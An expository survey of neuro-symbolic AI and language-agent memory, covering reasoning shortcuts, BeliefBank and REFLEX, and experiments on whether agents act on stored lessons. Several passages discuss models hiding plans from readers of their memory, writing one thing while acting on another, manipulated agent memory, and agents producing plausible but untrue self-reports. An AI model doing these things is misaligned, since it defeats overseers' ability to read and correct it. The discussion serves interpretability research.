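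A stored fact can also become outdated when another fact changes. If a carrot is in the fridge and someone moves the fridge from the kitchen to the garage, a note that the carrot is in the kitchen should change too. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) describes a memory called StateGraph that looks for such dependent facts and checks whether anything else still supports them. The current version does not evaluate decisions about actions, so it does not show whether correcting the memory also corrects what an agent does.

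The most direct test of an edit comes from a system that doesn't play games. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) presents a model that predicts another agent's destination from part of its path. The model has explicit entries for which of 24 places the other agent believes are open. After the model had processed half of a path, the researchers edited these entries to mark the agent's actual goal as closed and the alternatives as open. The predictions shifted in the expected direction. The evidence is strongest for agents that were not in the training data, because the effect held up for them when the researchers averaged the results for each agent. Most of the alternatives were already marked as open, so the test mainly shows the effect of closing one place. The edited entries also represent another agent's beliefs, and the model outputs a prediction rather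 than an action of its own.

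## Reasoning shortcuts: symbols that do not mean what their names say

A system evidently uses a stored fact if editing that fact changes what the system does, but the fact's name may still not match its meaning. This mismatch can occur in any hybrid that learns what its symbols stand for. Researchers have studied it most closely in systems where a neural network turns raw input into named symbols, a fixed logical theory derives an answer from them, and training checks only the answer. DeepProbLog, which feeds a classifier's outputs into a probabilistic logic program, is the best-known example.

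### Learning digits from their sums

The standard task is to add two handwritten digits. The network looks at two images and gives a probability to every pair of digits they might show. The rules of addition then give each possible answer a probability:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over every c from which the rules derive y

Here x is the input, c is a set of values for the symbols, and y is the answer. For y = 9, the sum covers ten pairs, from (0, 9) to (9, 0). Training raises the probability of the correct total without using labels for the digit in either image. The design is attractive because answers are often easier to collect than labels for the symbols.

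Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, show what can go wrong with a training set of two examples:

| Images | Correct total | Intended reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 9 | 4 + 5 | 3 + 6 |
| 3 and 2 | 5 | 3 + 2 | 1 + 4 |

A network that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 gets both totals right, so training does not favor the intended reading over this one. Two more examples would leave only the intended reading. An example with two 5s and a total of 10 would force the network to read 5 correctly, and the first row would then determine 4. An example with 5 and 3 and a total of 8 would force it to read 3 correctly, and the second row would then determine 2.

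With a full set of examples, digit addition has no shortcuts, provided that the same network reads each image separately. Pairs of identical digits have the totals 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18, and each total fixes one digit. A network that reads both images together could still swap the left digit with the right one. Weaker training leaves more room for error. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with three images and no totals, where the only requirement is that the first two digits add up to the third. A network can satisfy this rule by reading every image as 0.

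Suppose a car must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian will still stop correctly, so even training data that cover every possible scene may not correct the mistake. If someone reuses the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will not stop for pedestrians then. The car's explanations are also wrong, since it reports stopping for a light that isn't there. Even a formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would apply only to the symbol "pedestrian", which may not correspond to actual pedestrians.

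### The definition

Marconato and colleagues adapt their formal definition from an earlier paper, *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023). Let g be the true values of the symbols, and let α(g) be the values that the network reports when the true ones are g. Let β(c) be the answer that the rules derive from c. In the simplest case, where the network always reports the same values for the same g, α is a reasoning shortcut if

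1. α(g) differs from g for at least one g,
2. the network is able to learn α, and
3. β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the training data.

Under the third condition, the misreading never changes an answer during training. The first also covers networks that read all the training data correctly and make mistakes only on new combinations.

The definition makes it possible to count shortcuts. Take two bits, and let the answer be 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. There are 4⁴ = 256 ways to map the four pairs of bits to pairs of bits. The answers stay right only if each pair maps to one of the two pairs with the same answer, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 maps. One is the intended map, and the other 15 are shortcuts. If the same network reads each bit separately, the only shortcut is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

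If M combinations of symbol values lead to the same answer, they multiply the number of maps by M^M. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, for example, so they multiply it by ten billion, unless the network has to read each digit separately.

When the count of reasoning shortcuts is zero for DeepProbLog or a similar system, a network that fits all the answers perfectly must give the symbols their intended meanings, at least on the kinds of input that occur in training. In a semantic encoding, by contrast, the designer fixes the meaning of each unit from the start.

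### A lamp with the wrong history

The same thing can happen to a state that a system carries from step to step. In an invented example, a camera watches a push button that switches a kitchen lamp on and off. A network classifies each short clip as showing a press or not, and a written rule changes the stored state after a press and otherwise leaves it alone. The lamp is off at the start. Training checks only the final state, and every recording has an even number of clips.

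Suppose the network reports every press as no press, and the reverse:

| Clip | Was there a press? | Network's report | Lamp | Stored state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | on | off |
| 2 | no | yes | on | on |
| 3 | yes | no | off | on |
| 4 | yes | no | on | on |

The system is counting the clips without a press, but its final state is right for this recording and every other recording of even length. In an even number of clips, the presses and the non-presses are either both odd in number or both even, so they leave the lamp in the same state. In an odd number of clips, exactly one of the two is odd, so the stored state is wrong after every odd step. The system's answers are 100% correct in training, but its reports about the button are 0% correct.

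The system's log accurately records the stored state in words a person can read. Changing that state after the first clip also changes the final answer exactly as the rule predicts. Neither reading the log nor editing the state reveals that the symbols do not mean what their names say, but testing the system on a single recording of odd length would.

### Shortcuts in trained systems

The definition describes what a network could learn, so finding out what networks actually learn requires experiments. In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026) trained systems on digit arithmetic, with ten runs per task, and looked for cases where the answer was right but a digit was wrong. Xu found 94 such cases in 40,000 evaluations, and all of them involved a product of zero. If one digit is 0, the product is 0 regardless of the others, so an error in another digit doesn't change the answer.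 When Xu changed the rule so that 7 acted as 0 had, all the errors moved to cases involving 7.

These are misreadings of individual images, not digits that the network consistently gives the wrong meaning. Xu estimated that ordinary, independent mistakes would have produced 6.2 cases per run. The observed number was 9.4, so training increased the count by about half. The low count and where the cases occur both fit the theory, since most answers in these tasks constrain the digits much more tightly than an answer of zero does.

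Hidden errors were far more common on a task with looser rules. Each scene in the CLE4EVR benchmark has two objects, each with a colour, shape, material and size. Xu trained twenty models on the benchmark's rule, using a synthetic front end instead of the rendered scenes, and found 20,223 cases where the answer was right but the symbols were wrong, or about 1,000 per model.

Systems that follow a task over time face the same ambiguity. Marconato and colleagues discuss work by Umili and colleagues (2024) on agents that learn by trial and error to carry out instructions in temporal logic, such as "reach the pickaxe and the gem before the door, and always avoid the lava". A network identifies the objects, and an automaton built from the instruction tracks progress. Since the order of the pickaxe and the gem doesn't matter, the network can swap their names without losing reward. Umili and colleagues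 devised a way to count such shortcuts more than a thousand times faster than by brute force, and found extremely large numbers of them in commonly used instructions. These shortcuts did not harm learning on a single task, because they swapped names without merging objects. They could do harm if the agent reused its symbols in a new task, such as one that required only the gem. The counts include all possible shortcuts and don't show how often a trained agent takes one.

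### What an inspector can compute

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the search for shortcuts as a puzzle, which gives a way to check a system before training it. Each of the network's outputs must receive a value, and the rules restrict which values can go together. The intended assignment is one solution, and any other solution is a shortcut. In the paper's first example, four outputs must take different values from 0 to 3. The first and last must add up to 3, as must the middle two. The puzzle has eight solutions, so seven of them are shortcuts.

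They prove three results about how hard such puzzles can get.

Deciding whether a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete. An inspector can prove that a task has a shortcut by presenting one alternative assignment, which anyone can check quickly. No one knows how to give an equally short proof that a task has none, and most computer scientists doubt that such a proof exists in general. In the worst case, every known method for deciding the question takes time that grows exponentially with the number of symbols.

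Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true. Counting can be hard even when finding a single shortcut is easy, so an inspector who wants to know how ambiguous a large task is usually has to settle for an estimate. The tool countrss provides one, with a statistical guarantee that it is probably close to the true number.

A repair adds constraints that fix certain outputs to their intended values. Finding a minimal repair is NP-hard when the constraints must come from a given set and each may fix several outputs at once. An inspector can remove every shortcut by fixing enough outputs, but may be unable to tell whether fixing far fewer would have worked.

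A simpler check would be to swap two values and see whether the rules still hold. A task passes if every such swap breaks the rules. If each output must have a different value, a task without shortcuts always passes, but Takemura and colleagues show that a task with shortcuts can pass too. Their example works like an oven dial with the settings off, low and high, where each click moves it to the next setting and high goes back to off. A network could read off as low, low as high, and high as off, and the dial would still seem to move one setting per click. Swapping only two settings would break this pattern, so the task passes the check despite having a shortcut. One correct label is enough to rule out the false readings.

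These results concern the worst case, and checking for a shortcut took about half a second or less on each of eight benchmarks. The search stopped after 10,000 solutions. The last column shows how many labels a simple repair procedure added, fixing one output at a time:

| Benchmark | Outputs | Shortcuts | Labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 2 |
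| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (reduced) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | at least 10,000 | repair failed |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | repair failed |

The four MNIST tasks use handwritten digits, Kandinsky and CLE4EVR use patterns of objects, and the last two are about driving. One or two labels were enough to solve the digit tasks, while Kandinsky and BDD-OIA needed a label for every output. The counts for the last four rows probably make those benchmarks look worse than they are, because Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight made-up examples for each, and more examples can only remove shortcuts.

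The hardness of minimal repair doesn't explain the failure on either SDD-OIA or CLE4EVR, though they see the SDD-OIA failure as consistent with it. Each step of the procedure fixes an output it hasn't fixed before, so it should have finished after at most 21 steps on SDD-OIA and eight on CLE4EVR. The cause is more likely how they encoded or ran the tasks.

Xu found a different problem in the same paper. Takemura and colleagues propose treating two shortcuts as the same fault if a single renaming of values, applied to all the outputs, turns one into the other. This makes sense for digits, but not when one output is a colour and another a shape. CLE4EVR can be made to fit the definition by padding every list of values to the same length, but then 90.91% of pairs of solutions look unrelated, and which pairs do depends on the order of the attributes in a configuration file. When Xu allowed each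 output its own renaming, the figure was 0%. The three hardness results don't rely on the faulty definition.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to label some of the symbols. In the lamp example, one clip correctly labeled "press" is enough, because the network could then go wrong only by reporting a press in every clip, which would give wrong final states. For the puzzle with four outputs and eight solutions, two labels are enough. If the first output is labeled 0, the last must be 3, and a label for either middle output determines the other. But in the worst case, people would have to label every combination of symbols. If the system learns its rules as well as its symbols, even accurate symbols don't guarantee that the rules are right.

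Marconato and colleagues list ten remedies and record whether each one prevented all shortcuts on four groups of benchmarks. Of the 40 combinations, 26 have no result. These are five of the ten:

| Remedy | Cost | Did it prevent all shortcuts? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the symbols | annotation, possibly of every combination | yes on digits, Kandinsky and CLE4EVR; no on BDD-OIA |
| A few typical examples of each symbol | little annotation, but the symbols must form distinct clusters | yes on digits, Kandinsky and CLE4EVR; no on BDD-OIA |
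| Several tasks at once | correct answers for every task | yes on digits; otherwise untested |
| Reconstruction of the input | an additional network, hard to train on real scenes | yes on digits; otherwise untested |
| Reading each object separately | a way to isolate the objects | no on Kandinsky; otherwise untested |

Researchers have tested four of the ten remedies on BDD-OIA, the benchmark closest to a real application, and none of the four prevented all the shortcuts there.

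The choice of extra tasks matters. If the network in the two-example digit problem must also predict correctly whether the first digit is greater than the second, the earlier shortcut is ruled out. But reading 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 still gives the right answers to both tasks. Marconato and colleagues recommend asking for the product instead, and say that the sum and the product together leave only the intended reading. That isn't quite true of these two examples, because a network that swaps 2 with 3 and 4 with 5 still gets every sum and product right. Asking for the sum, the product and the comparison does work, because the sum and the product determine which two digits are present and the comparison determines their order.

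Reconstruction requires the system to redraw its input from the symbols. A network that maps both 2 and 5 to the symbol "4" will fail, because the symbol doesn't determine which digit to draw. But a network that consistently swaps two symbols loses no information, so it can still redraw every input. Reconstruction would therefore not help with the lamp, where the reversed reports contain as much information as correct ones.

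How designers couple the logic to the network also affects reasoning shortcuts. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) encode the rules and constraints in a single matrix. They conclude from their experiments that such choices are critical for reducing shortcuts.

If some shortcuts remain, a system can still flag which of its symbols are doubtful. The bears method trains several networks that all give the right answers, but trains them to differ in how they use the symbols. One network might label pedestrians as red lights while another does the opposite. Averaging their predictions then gives low confidence for both symbols but high confidence for green lights, which all the networks identify in the same way. Ordinary systems tend to be very confident even about symbols with the wrong meaning. In experiments,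 bears produced much better warnings than ordinary systems, but it requires training five to ten networks. A newer method, NeSyDM, needs only one network and did as well or better. Neither method corrects the symbols, but the warnings show where labels would be most useful.

These warnings require a network that can represent dependencies between symbols. Suppose a recording of the lamp has two clips and the lamp is on at the end. A network that accounts for the shortcut should give a probability of one half to "press, then no press" and one half to "no press, then press". Many systems treat the symbols as independent to simplify the calculations. If such a system gives a press in each clip a probability of one half, it also gives a probability of one quarter to two presses and one quarter to none, both of which would leave the lamp off. It therefore can't express uncertainty about the symbols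 without lowering the probability it gives to the correct answer, that the lamp is on.

### Testing a named symbol

Defenders of this design can reply that a named symbol can at least be tested. Anyone with a few labelled clips can check whether the network applies "press" correctly. Marra and colleagues add that users can correct a wrong symbol and follow the correction through the rules to the answer. They concede that an explanation based on these symbols and rules is faithful only to the logical part of the system, and doesn't explain how the network arrived at its symbols.

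A named symbol is easier to test than an unlabelled vector because it requires only test data. To test a vector, someone must first train a probe, which takes more labels, and a poor result may be the probe's fault. But vectors can still be tested. In the GATA experiments, a probe recovered true relations from an ordinary recurrent state almost as well as from a graph whose edges had names but were trained without labels.

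Testing a named symbol also requires labels for it, and designers use this method largely because they lack those labels. Without labels, one can train several networks and compare their symbols. Disagreement reveals a shortcut, but agreement is only weak evidence against one, since all the networks may have learned the same shortcut. Names may also make people less likely to test. Marconato and colleagues point out that people tend to assume a symbol means what it is called, because in ordinary logic programming the programmer makes sure it does.

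The test result also depends on which point in a recording someone checks. A person who compared the lamp's stored state with its real state only at the end of each training recording would find no errors, however many recordings they checked.

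## Language models with a separate store of stated beliefs

A language model can state beliefs in ordinary English. Because it learned its words from a huge amount of human writing, the risk that its word "carrot" means something else is much lower than for a symbol in a network that learns only from final answers. The model may still not believe what it writes.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer isn't a recurrent network in the strict sense. A recurrent network compresses the past into a state of fixed size. A transformer keeps the text so far in front of it, along with the activations it has computed for each word, and looks back over all of it to produce the next word. But designers can put a store of readable sentences beside the model, whose weights and activations are as hard to read as any recurrent state. An agent built on a language model also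 carries this store from step to step:

y_t = π(x_t, M_t)

M_{t+1} = update(M_t, x_t, y_t)

Here x_t is what the agent observes at step t, M_t is the store, π is the language model with fixed weights, and y_t is its output. The store has the same role as the hidden state h in a recurrent network, except that anyone can read the store. In the earlier table of symbolic and neural parts, this design has a readable state and unreadable transitions.

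### BeliefBank

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) asked a language model many yes-or-no questions about 85 kinds of animal and plant and stored its answers. The model answered yes far too often, for example when asked whether a poodle is a bathroom. It answered yes for about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of its yes answers were correct.

Each entry in the store has a sentence, a label (true or false) and a weight between 0 and 1, which is the model's confidence in its answer. Constraints link the entries, such as the rule that if something is a dog, it has a tail. The researchers drew 2,612 constraints from public databases of common sense and word meanings, and gave each a penalty. A solver then looks for the set of labels that minimizes the sum of the weights of the model's overruled answers and the penalties of the violated constraints.

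In one case, the model answered that a pine is a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. Suppose the weights of these answers are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Suppose also that the penalty is 1 if a tree isn't a plant, and 2 if a plant is also a vertebrate. (These numbers are invented.) The solver compares all eight combinations of labels, including these four:

| Change to the store | Cost of overruled answers | Penalties | Total |
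|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| A pine is not a vertebrate | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| A pine is not a plant | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 |
| A pine is neither a plant nor a tree | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |

The other four repairs each have a penalty of at least 1.6, so the solver labels "a pine is a vertebrate" false. This reverses the model's most confident answer, because the two less confident answers support each other. If the model had not been asked whether a pine is a tree, the repair with the lowest penalty would have been to label "a pine is a plant" false.

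Repairs can also introduce errors. The model correctly labeled "a rat is a cat" false, but it labeled "a rat catches mice" and "a rat has a tail" true. Several constraints treated such facts as weak evidence that something is a cat. Together they outweighed both the model's correct answer and a strong constraint against the claim, so the solver changed the stored label for "a rat is a cat" to true.

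The solver edits labels in the store, not the network's weights, so a repair doesn't change the model's own answers. The store starts as a record of those answers, but every label the solver flips contradicts the answer the model gave. A good repair therefore makes the store more accurate about the world and less accurate about the model. Kassner and colleagues attribute the stored beliefs to the overall system, which includes the solver and the store. That seems fair, since they count the stored labels as the system's answers.

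They also tested a way for the store to influence the model. Before each new question, a program could add three stored sentences about the same animal or plant to the model's prompt as reminders. For example, the model wrongly said that swallows have gills, but answered correctly once reminded that a swallow is not a fish. False reminders also changed its answers. After reading that a poodle is not a mammal, the model no longer accepted that a poodle is a dog. Reminders about unrelated animals and plants made no significant difference, so the effect evidently depended on what the reminders said.

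The table shows the state of the store after all the questions. Consistency is the share of applicable constraints that the stored labels satisfy.

| Version | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answers alone | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| With relevant reminders | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| With the solver | 85.8% | 96.0% |
| With both | 86.6% | 97.0% |

The figures probably overstate the solver's accuracy. People labelled only some of the 12,525 test statements. The researchers derived the other labels by applying the same kinds of constraint that the solver used, so answers that satisfied the constraints were likely to match the answer key.

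In a small further test, a person corrected all the false beliefs in the store, six on average, after the first tenth of the questions. The system then continued with the solver but without reminders. Final accuracy and consistency each rose by 2 percentage points, on top of the gain from the corrected beliefs themselves. The corrections spread to other beliefs through the constraints, since the system never gave them to the network.

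### REFLEX

*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, the successor to BeliefBank, which gets its constraints from the model instead of from people. For each possible answer to a multiple-choice question, REFLEX prompts the model for statements that would together imply that answer. Further queries check whether the model rates each statement as true and the implication as valid. REFLEX then repeats the process for the supporting statements, to a fixed depth. It also adds the negation of every statement, with a rule that exactly one of the two should be true. The resulting belief graph typically has more than 350 nodes, and a solver repairs it much as in BeliefBank.

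One question was about what happens when ice is heated. The model rated as true that heating ice makes it melt, that melting results in a puddle, and that these two statements imply that heating ice will leave a puddle. But it rated that conclusion false when queried about it directly. The solver reversed this rating, which gave the correct answer. A person who read only the model's explanation would have seen a sensible argument, but not that the model rated its conclusion false.

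Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on three sets of science and reasoning questions:

| Questions | Consistency, model alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

The solver minimises violations of the same rules that define consistency, so the rise in consistency mainly shows that the solver works. The accuracy columns are more informative because the answer key did not come from the constraints. Making the answers more consistent barely improved their accuracy.

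The model's mistakes help explain this. In a sample of 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong, about 30% involved a missing rule. For instance, REFLEX concluded that a person can't survive the loss of a lung, because the graph lacked the rule that one lung is enough. In about another 30%, a false belief remained after the repair. About 10% involved a bad rule. For example, the model reasoned that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour, because some people don't mind not moving for an hour and breathing is a kind of movement.

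Kassner and colleagues call the explanations faithful to the overall system, but make no claim about how the language model reasons internally. REFLEX takes its answer from the repaired graph, so the graph shows how the system reached the answer. Kassner and colleagues leave writing the repairs back into the model to future work. The Eiffel Tower edit described earlier changed some related answers but not others, which suggests that writing the repairs back would be difficult.

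Even before any repair, the graph is a limited account of the model. REFLEX counts a statement as a belief if the model answers yes when asked whether it is true. But a yes to "Do mammals give live birth?" doesn't show that the model relied on this when it answered a question about giraffes. The links are inferences that the model accepts, though it may not have made any of them. Direct questions can also produce conflicting answers. When the researchers hid the rules about negation from the solver, consistency on a set of development questions fell from 96.1% to 90.4%, a larger drop than for any other type of rule. The model had apparently often given the same verdict on a statement and its negation, and in such cases it isn't clear that it has a belief to record.

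### Code for a logic solver

A language model can also write its premises as code and leave the reasoning to a logic solver. *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (Chen, 2025) compares this with building the logic into a network. The network is a new design, the Logic Neural Network, in which each neuron learns to act as one of the 16 possible logic gates with two inputs. Chen doesn't test IBM's similarly named Logical Neural Networks, because they need someone to write the formulas for each task in advance, which is impractical when questions can be on any subject.

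On two standard classification tasks, this network was about as accurate as an ordinary one, with 78.6% against 75.3% on a small medical dataset and 84.8% against 84.9% on census data. A reader can tell which gate each neuron has become, but the network for the medical data has 640 gates, and Chen points out that nobody can follow a line of reasoning through that many. A network of gates also lacks the general knowledge that a language model has. For these two reasons, Chen prefers the language model with a solver.

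In that system, a language model writes premises in English, a second one translates them into code, and a solver called Clingo derives the answer. A sentence such as "If Sam owns a cow, Sam is a farmer" becomes a rule much like those in the kitchen program. During translation, another program blocks any output that would break the grammar of the code, which reduced the share of questions left without an answer from 17.8% to 1.5%.

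The system correctly answered 54.5% of the questions in StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, where guessing would get about half right. The language model that wrote the premises scored 60.6% when it reasoned in English without a solver. The model's size alone doesn't seem to explain the system's low score, since an earlier system that combined the much stronger GPT-4 with a different solver reached only 54.0%.

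Chen attributes the loss to the translation, because both versions produce their facts in the same way and the solver's deductions are always valid. For example, the code may give one date as "1519" and another as "16th century", which the solver can't compare. But Chen also criticizes language models that reason in English because their conclusions may not come from their stated premises. Such a model can answer correctly even when its premises are inadequate, by using information it didn't write down, whereas a solver can use only the premises. This difference may explain part of the six-point gap, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the translation.

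Chen concedes that nobody can interpret how the model comes up with the premises or the code in the first two stages. He argues that this isn't a fundamental problem, because people judge a human argument by whether the conclusion follows from the premises, without asking how the speaker's brain retrieved those premises.

This is a reasonable standard for judging an argument, but it doesn't show which beliefs the system holds. The code faithfully records the solver's derivation, and changing a premise changes the answer exactly as the rules require. But the model chooses premises separately for each question, and nothing in the design stops it from writing incompatible premises for the next one.

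### The case for reading an agent's files

A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model to pursue a goal, and keeps its observations, goals and plans in files as English sentences. In 2023, Park and colleagues put such agents into a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent records what it sees in a list of memories. The language model rates the memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking people to vote for him.

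Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, argue that people can find out what such an agent believes by reading its files. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A sentence can play the role of a belief if it records how things are and helps to determine what the agent does.
2. The sentences in a language agent's memory play this role, because the language model forms plans on the basis of them.
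3. The agent's program fixes the role of each sentence by specifying how the model processes it.
4. The sentences are in a natural language that people can read.
5. So people can learn the agent's beliefs, goals and plans from its files.

They need the agent only to behave as if it had real mental states. They grant that the language model inside the agent is still as uninterpretable as before, and compare it with the human brain. People explain one another's actions by citing beliefs and desires, although nobody can find these by looking at neurons.

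One objection is to the third step. BabyAGI is a simple language agent that keeps a list of tasks. Suppose someone adds code that stores the opposite of every task and reverses it when the agent reads the list. If the task is to fetch the carrot, the file contains "Do not fetch the carrot", and the agent fetches the carrot. The agent behaves exactly as before, but anyone who reads the file literally will get every task wrong.

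A defender of the argument can reply that the wrapper is part of the agent's program, so anyone who reads the program will discover the reversal and can interpret the file correctly. On this view, the sentences needn't have their ordinary meanings, as long as the agent's design shows how to translate them. The translation is like the map from network states to sets of atoms in a semantic encoding, which readers also need to interpret the network.

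This reply works when the reversal is in ordinary code. But the code determines only which sentences reach the language model, and when. What the model does with a sentence depends on its weights. If a model had learned in training to write one thing and act on another, the translation between them would be in the weights, where someone reading the program wouldn't find it. Models that learn from human writing will presumably use plain English in the normal way most of the time. A more likely problem is that a sentence reaches the model but has no effect on what the model does, in which case the second step fails.

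Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also give a reason to think that the files leave out nothing important. Because the model's weights don't change while the agent runs, they argue, a model with a secret long-term plan would have to store it in the agent's memory, where it would no longer be secret. They are right that if only text passes from one call to the next, only that text can carry information about earlier events. GATA, by contrast, passes on a recurrent state that may contain more than its graph. However, the model wouldn't need to store a plan that follows from its weights, because it could work the plan out again at every call. A stored sentence might also convey something to the model that a human reader wouldn't notice.

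They also consider whether a model's stated reasoning might hide the real reasons for a plan, as Turpin and colleagues found with earlier models. They report that GPT-4 did not make the same errors when they tried to reproduce the result. They did not test whether agents act on their stored sentences.

### Whether agents act on what they store

Designers often assume that a readable store has benefits without testing for them. In *Thrill-K Architecture*, Singer, Bach and colleagues (2023) present a blueprint for putting a knowledge base beside a neural network. They list explainability among the design's "obvious advantages" but report no experiments. Testing is simple with language agents, because an experimenter can change the text in the store and watch what the agent does.

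Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, did this with four agent designs on tasks that included general knowledge, mathematics, websites and simulated household chores. The language models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents' memories contained both step-by-step records of earlier successful attempts at similar tasks and short lessons that a model had drawn from earlier attempts.

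The researchers emptied the records, shuffled their steps, or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks. They also emptied the lessons, corrupted key details, or replaced the text with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols. In agents that had both kinds of memory, changing the records substantially reduced success on most tasks, while changing or removing the lessons usually made almost no difference. Groups of agents with a shared memory showed the same pattern.

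ReasoningBank, one of the four designs, stores only lessons, so the records couldn't have distracted the agent from them. Removing the lessons lowered its success on all four kinds of web task. But corrupting them, or replacing them with irrelevant text or meaningless symbols, had a negligible effect and sometimes slightly improved the results. The agent did better with something in that part of the prompt, but its content hardly seemed to matter.

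This is the same failure as in the cooking games, where GATA's graph correctly recorded that the apple needed cutting but the agent didn't use that information. An agent may not act on a lesson in the file even when the lesson is clear and true. Across six Qwen3 models, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones succeeded more often but were about as insensitive to changes in the lessons as the smaller ones, even though each model had written its own lessons.

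The results for the records are more encouraging for people who want to read an agent's memory, since the records are also text and the agents did depend on them. Unfortunately, someone who wants a quick idea of what an agent has learned will naturally read the short lessons, which have the least influence on the agent, instead of many pages of past actions.

Zhao and colleagues also estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to the output of Qwen3-32B on household tasks. The lessons contributed little at any layer of the network, and the records contributed moderately. In the later layers, the agent's actions and observations in the current task contributed the most. Including those actions in the prompt also weakens Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's assurance that the model has no information that its outputs are driving an agent.

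Zhao and colleagues define faithful use as a change in behaviour when the memory changes, but they mostly report success rates, and an agent could follow an altered lesson and still complete the task. Their analysis of failures suggests that lessons do sometimes affect behaviour. They collected web tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. With Qwen3-32B on shopping tasks, they attributed 79% of these failures to lessons that distracted the agent from its goal. Lessons can't distract an agent that ignores them, although some of these failures may have been chance. Helpful and harmful effects may also partly cancel out in the average success rates. The experiments therefore show that agents don't reliably act on their lessons, but they don't show that agents never do.

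On general-knowledge questions, even the records often had little influence. An agent with its memory intact answered 48 of 100 questions correctly on one such test and 62 of 100 on another. Across all the kinds of alteration to the memory, scores ranged from 43 to 47 on the first test and from 63 to 65 on the second. Zhao and colleagues think training had already given the model much of the knowledge it needed. If so, the memory was a very incomplete account of the agent's knowledge.

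Other researchers look at single steps or single memories instead of overall success. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) classifies how the record of a past run affects an agent's next actions. The agent might use the record to correct a stored lesson or fill in a missing detail, or merely note that the record agrees with the current plan. The scheme counts a record as used even if the resulting action fails, but doesn't treat an earlier mention of the record as proof that the agent adopted it. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes comparing a model's behaviour without a given memory, with it, and with an altered version. The comparison is meant for choosing which memories to give the model, but it could also show a reader which entries affect the current answer.

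Altered memories can change what some agents do. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that manipulating an agent's memory of earlier interactions significantly changed its answers to multiple-choice questions. BeliefBank's model likewise changed its answer about poodles when given one false sentence that was specific and bore directly on the question. Zhao and colleagues found that many lessons in their agents' memories were instead vague or generic, and they recommend writing lessons that fit the task and situation. But their larger models still gave the lessons little attention, so better writing may not be enough.

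## Proposals for translating between internal state and natural language

People could try to translate a network's internal state instead of reading text stored beside the network. A bridging map is a function that translates between such a state and natural language or logic, in one direction or both. The five proposals below were made between 2015 and 2022, and only one came with experiments.

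### A running commentary

Jacob Cannell made the first proposal in a comment on *Concept Safety* (2015), a post by Kaj Sotala about whether an AI's concepts would resemble ours. Agents that learn by trial and error typically compress their history into an internal summary. Cannell suggested attaching a second recurrent network to this summary and training it to produce sentences that match the agent's thoughts. This commentary would run constantly and be saved to a log file, and the agent would control whether it also spoke the sentences aloud. He thought networks could describe internal states because they had recently learned to caption images. He admitted that the agent might eventually realise that people were reading the log, but expected them to have learned a good deal by then.

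Sotala liked the idea but pointed out that the agent's concepts would keep changing as it learned. The earlier network that stored two facts as their sum and difference is an example. A reader could learn that half the sum of its two coordinates is 1 when the carrot is in the fridge and 0 when it isn't. If further training led the network to store the two facts separately, half the sum would be 0.5 both when the carrot was in a closed fridge and when an open fridge had no carrot in it. The reader would need retraining, but there would be no reliable examples to train it on because nobody would know for certain what the new states meant. People can make examples for image captioning by looking at photographs and describing them, but they can't do this with internal states.

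Cannell replied that everything should be trained together. The reward that trained the agent's other outputs would also train its language, so the sentences would adapt as the concepts changed. This deals with the changing state, but it doesn't supply the missing examples. If people reward sentences that they find helpful or plausible, the agent will learn to produce helpful or plausible sentences, whether or not they describe its state.

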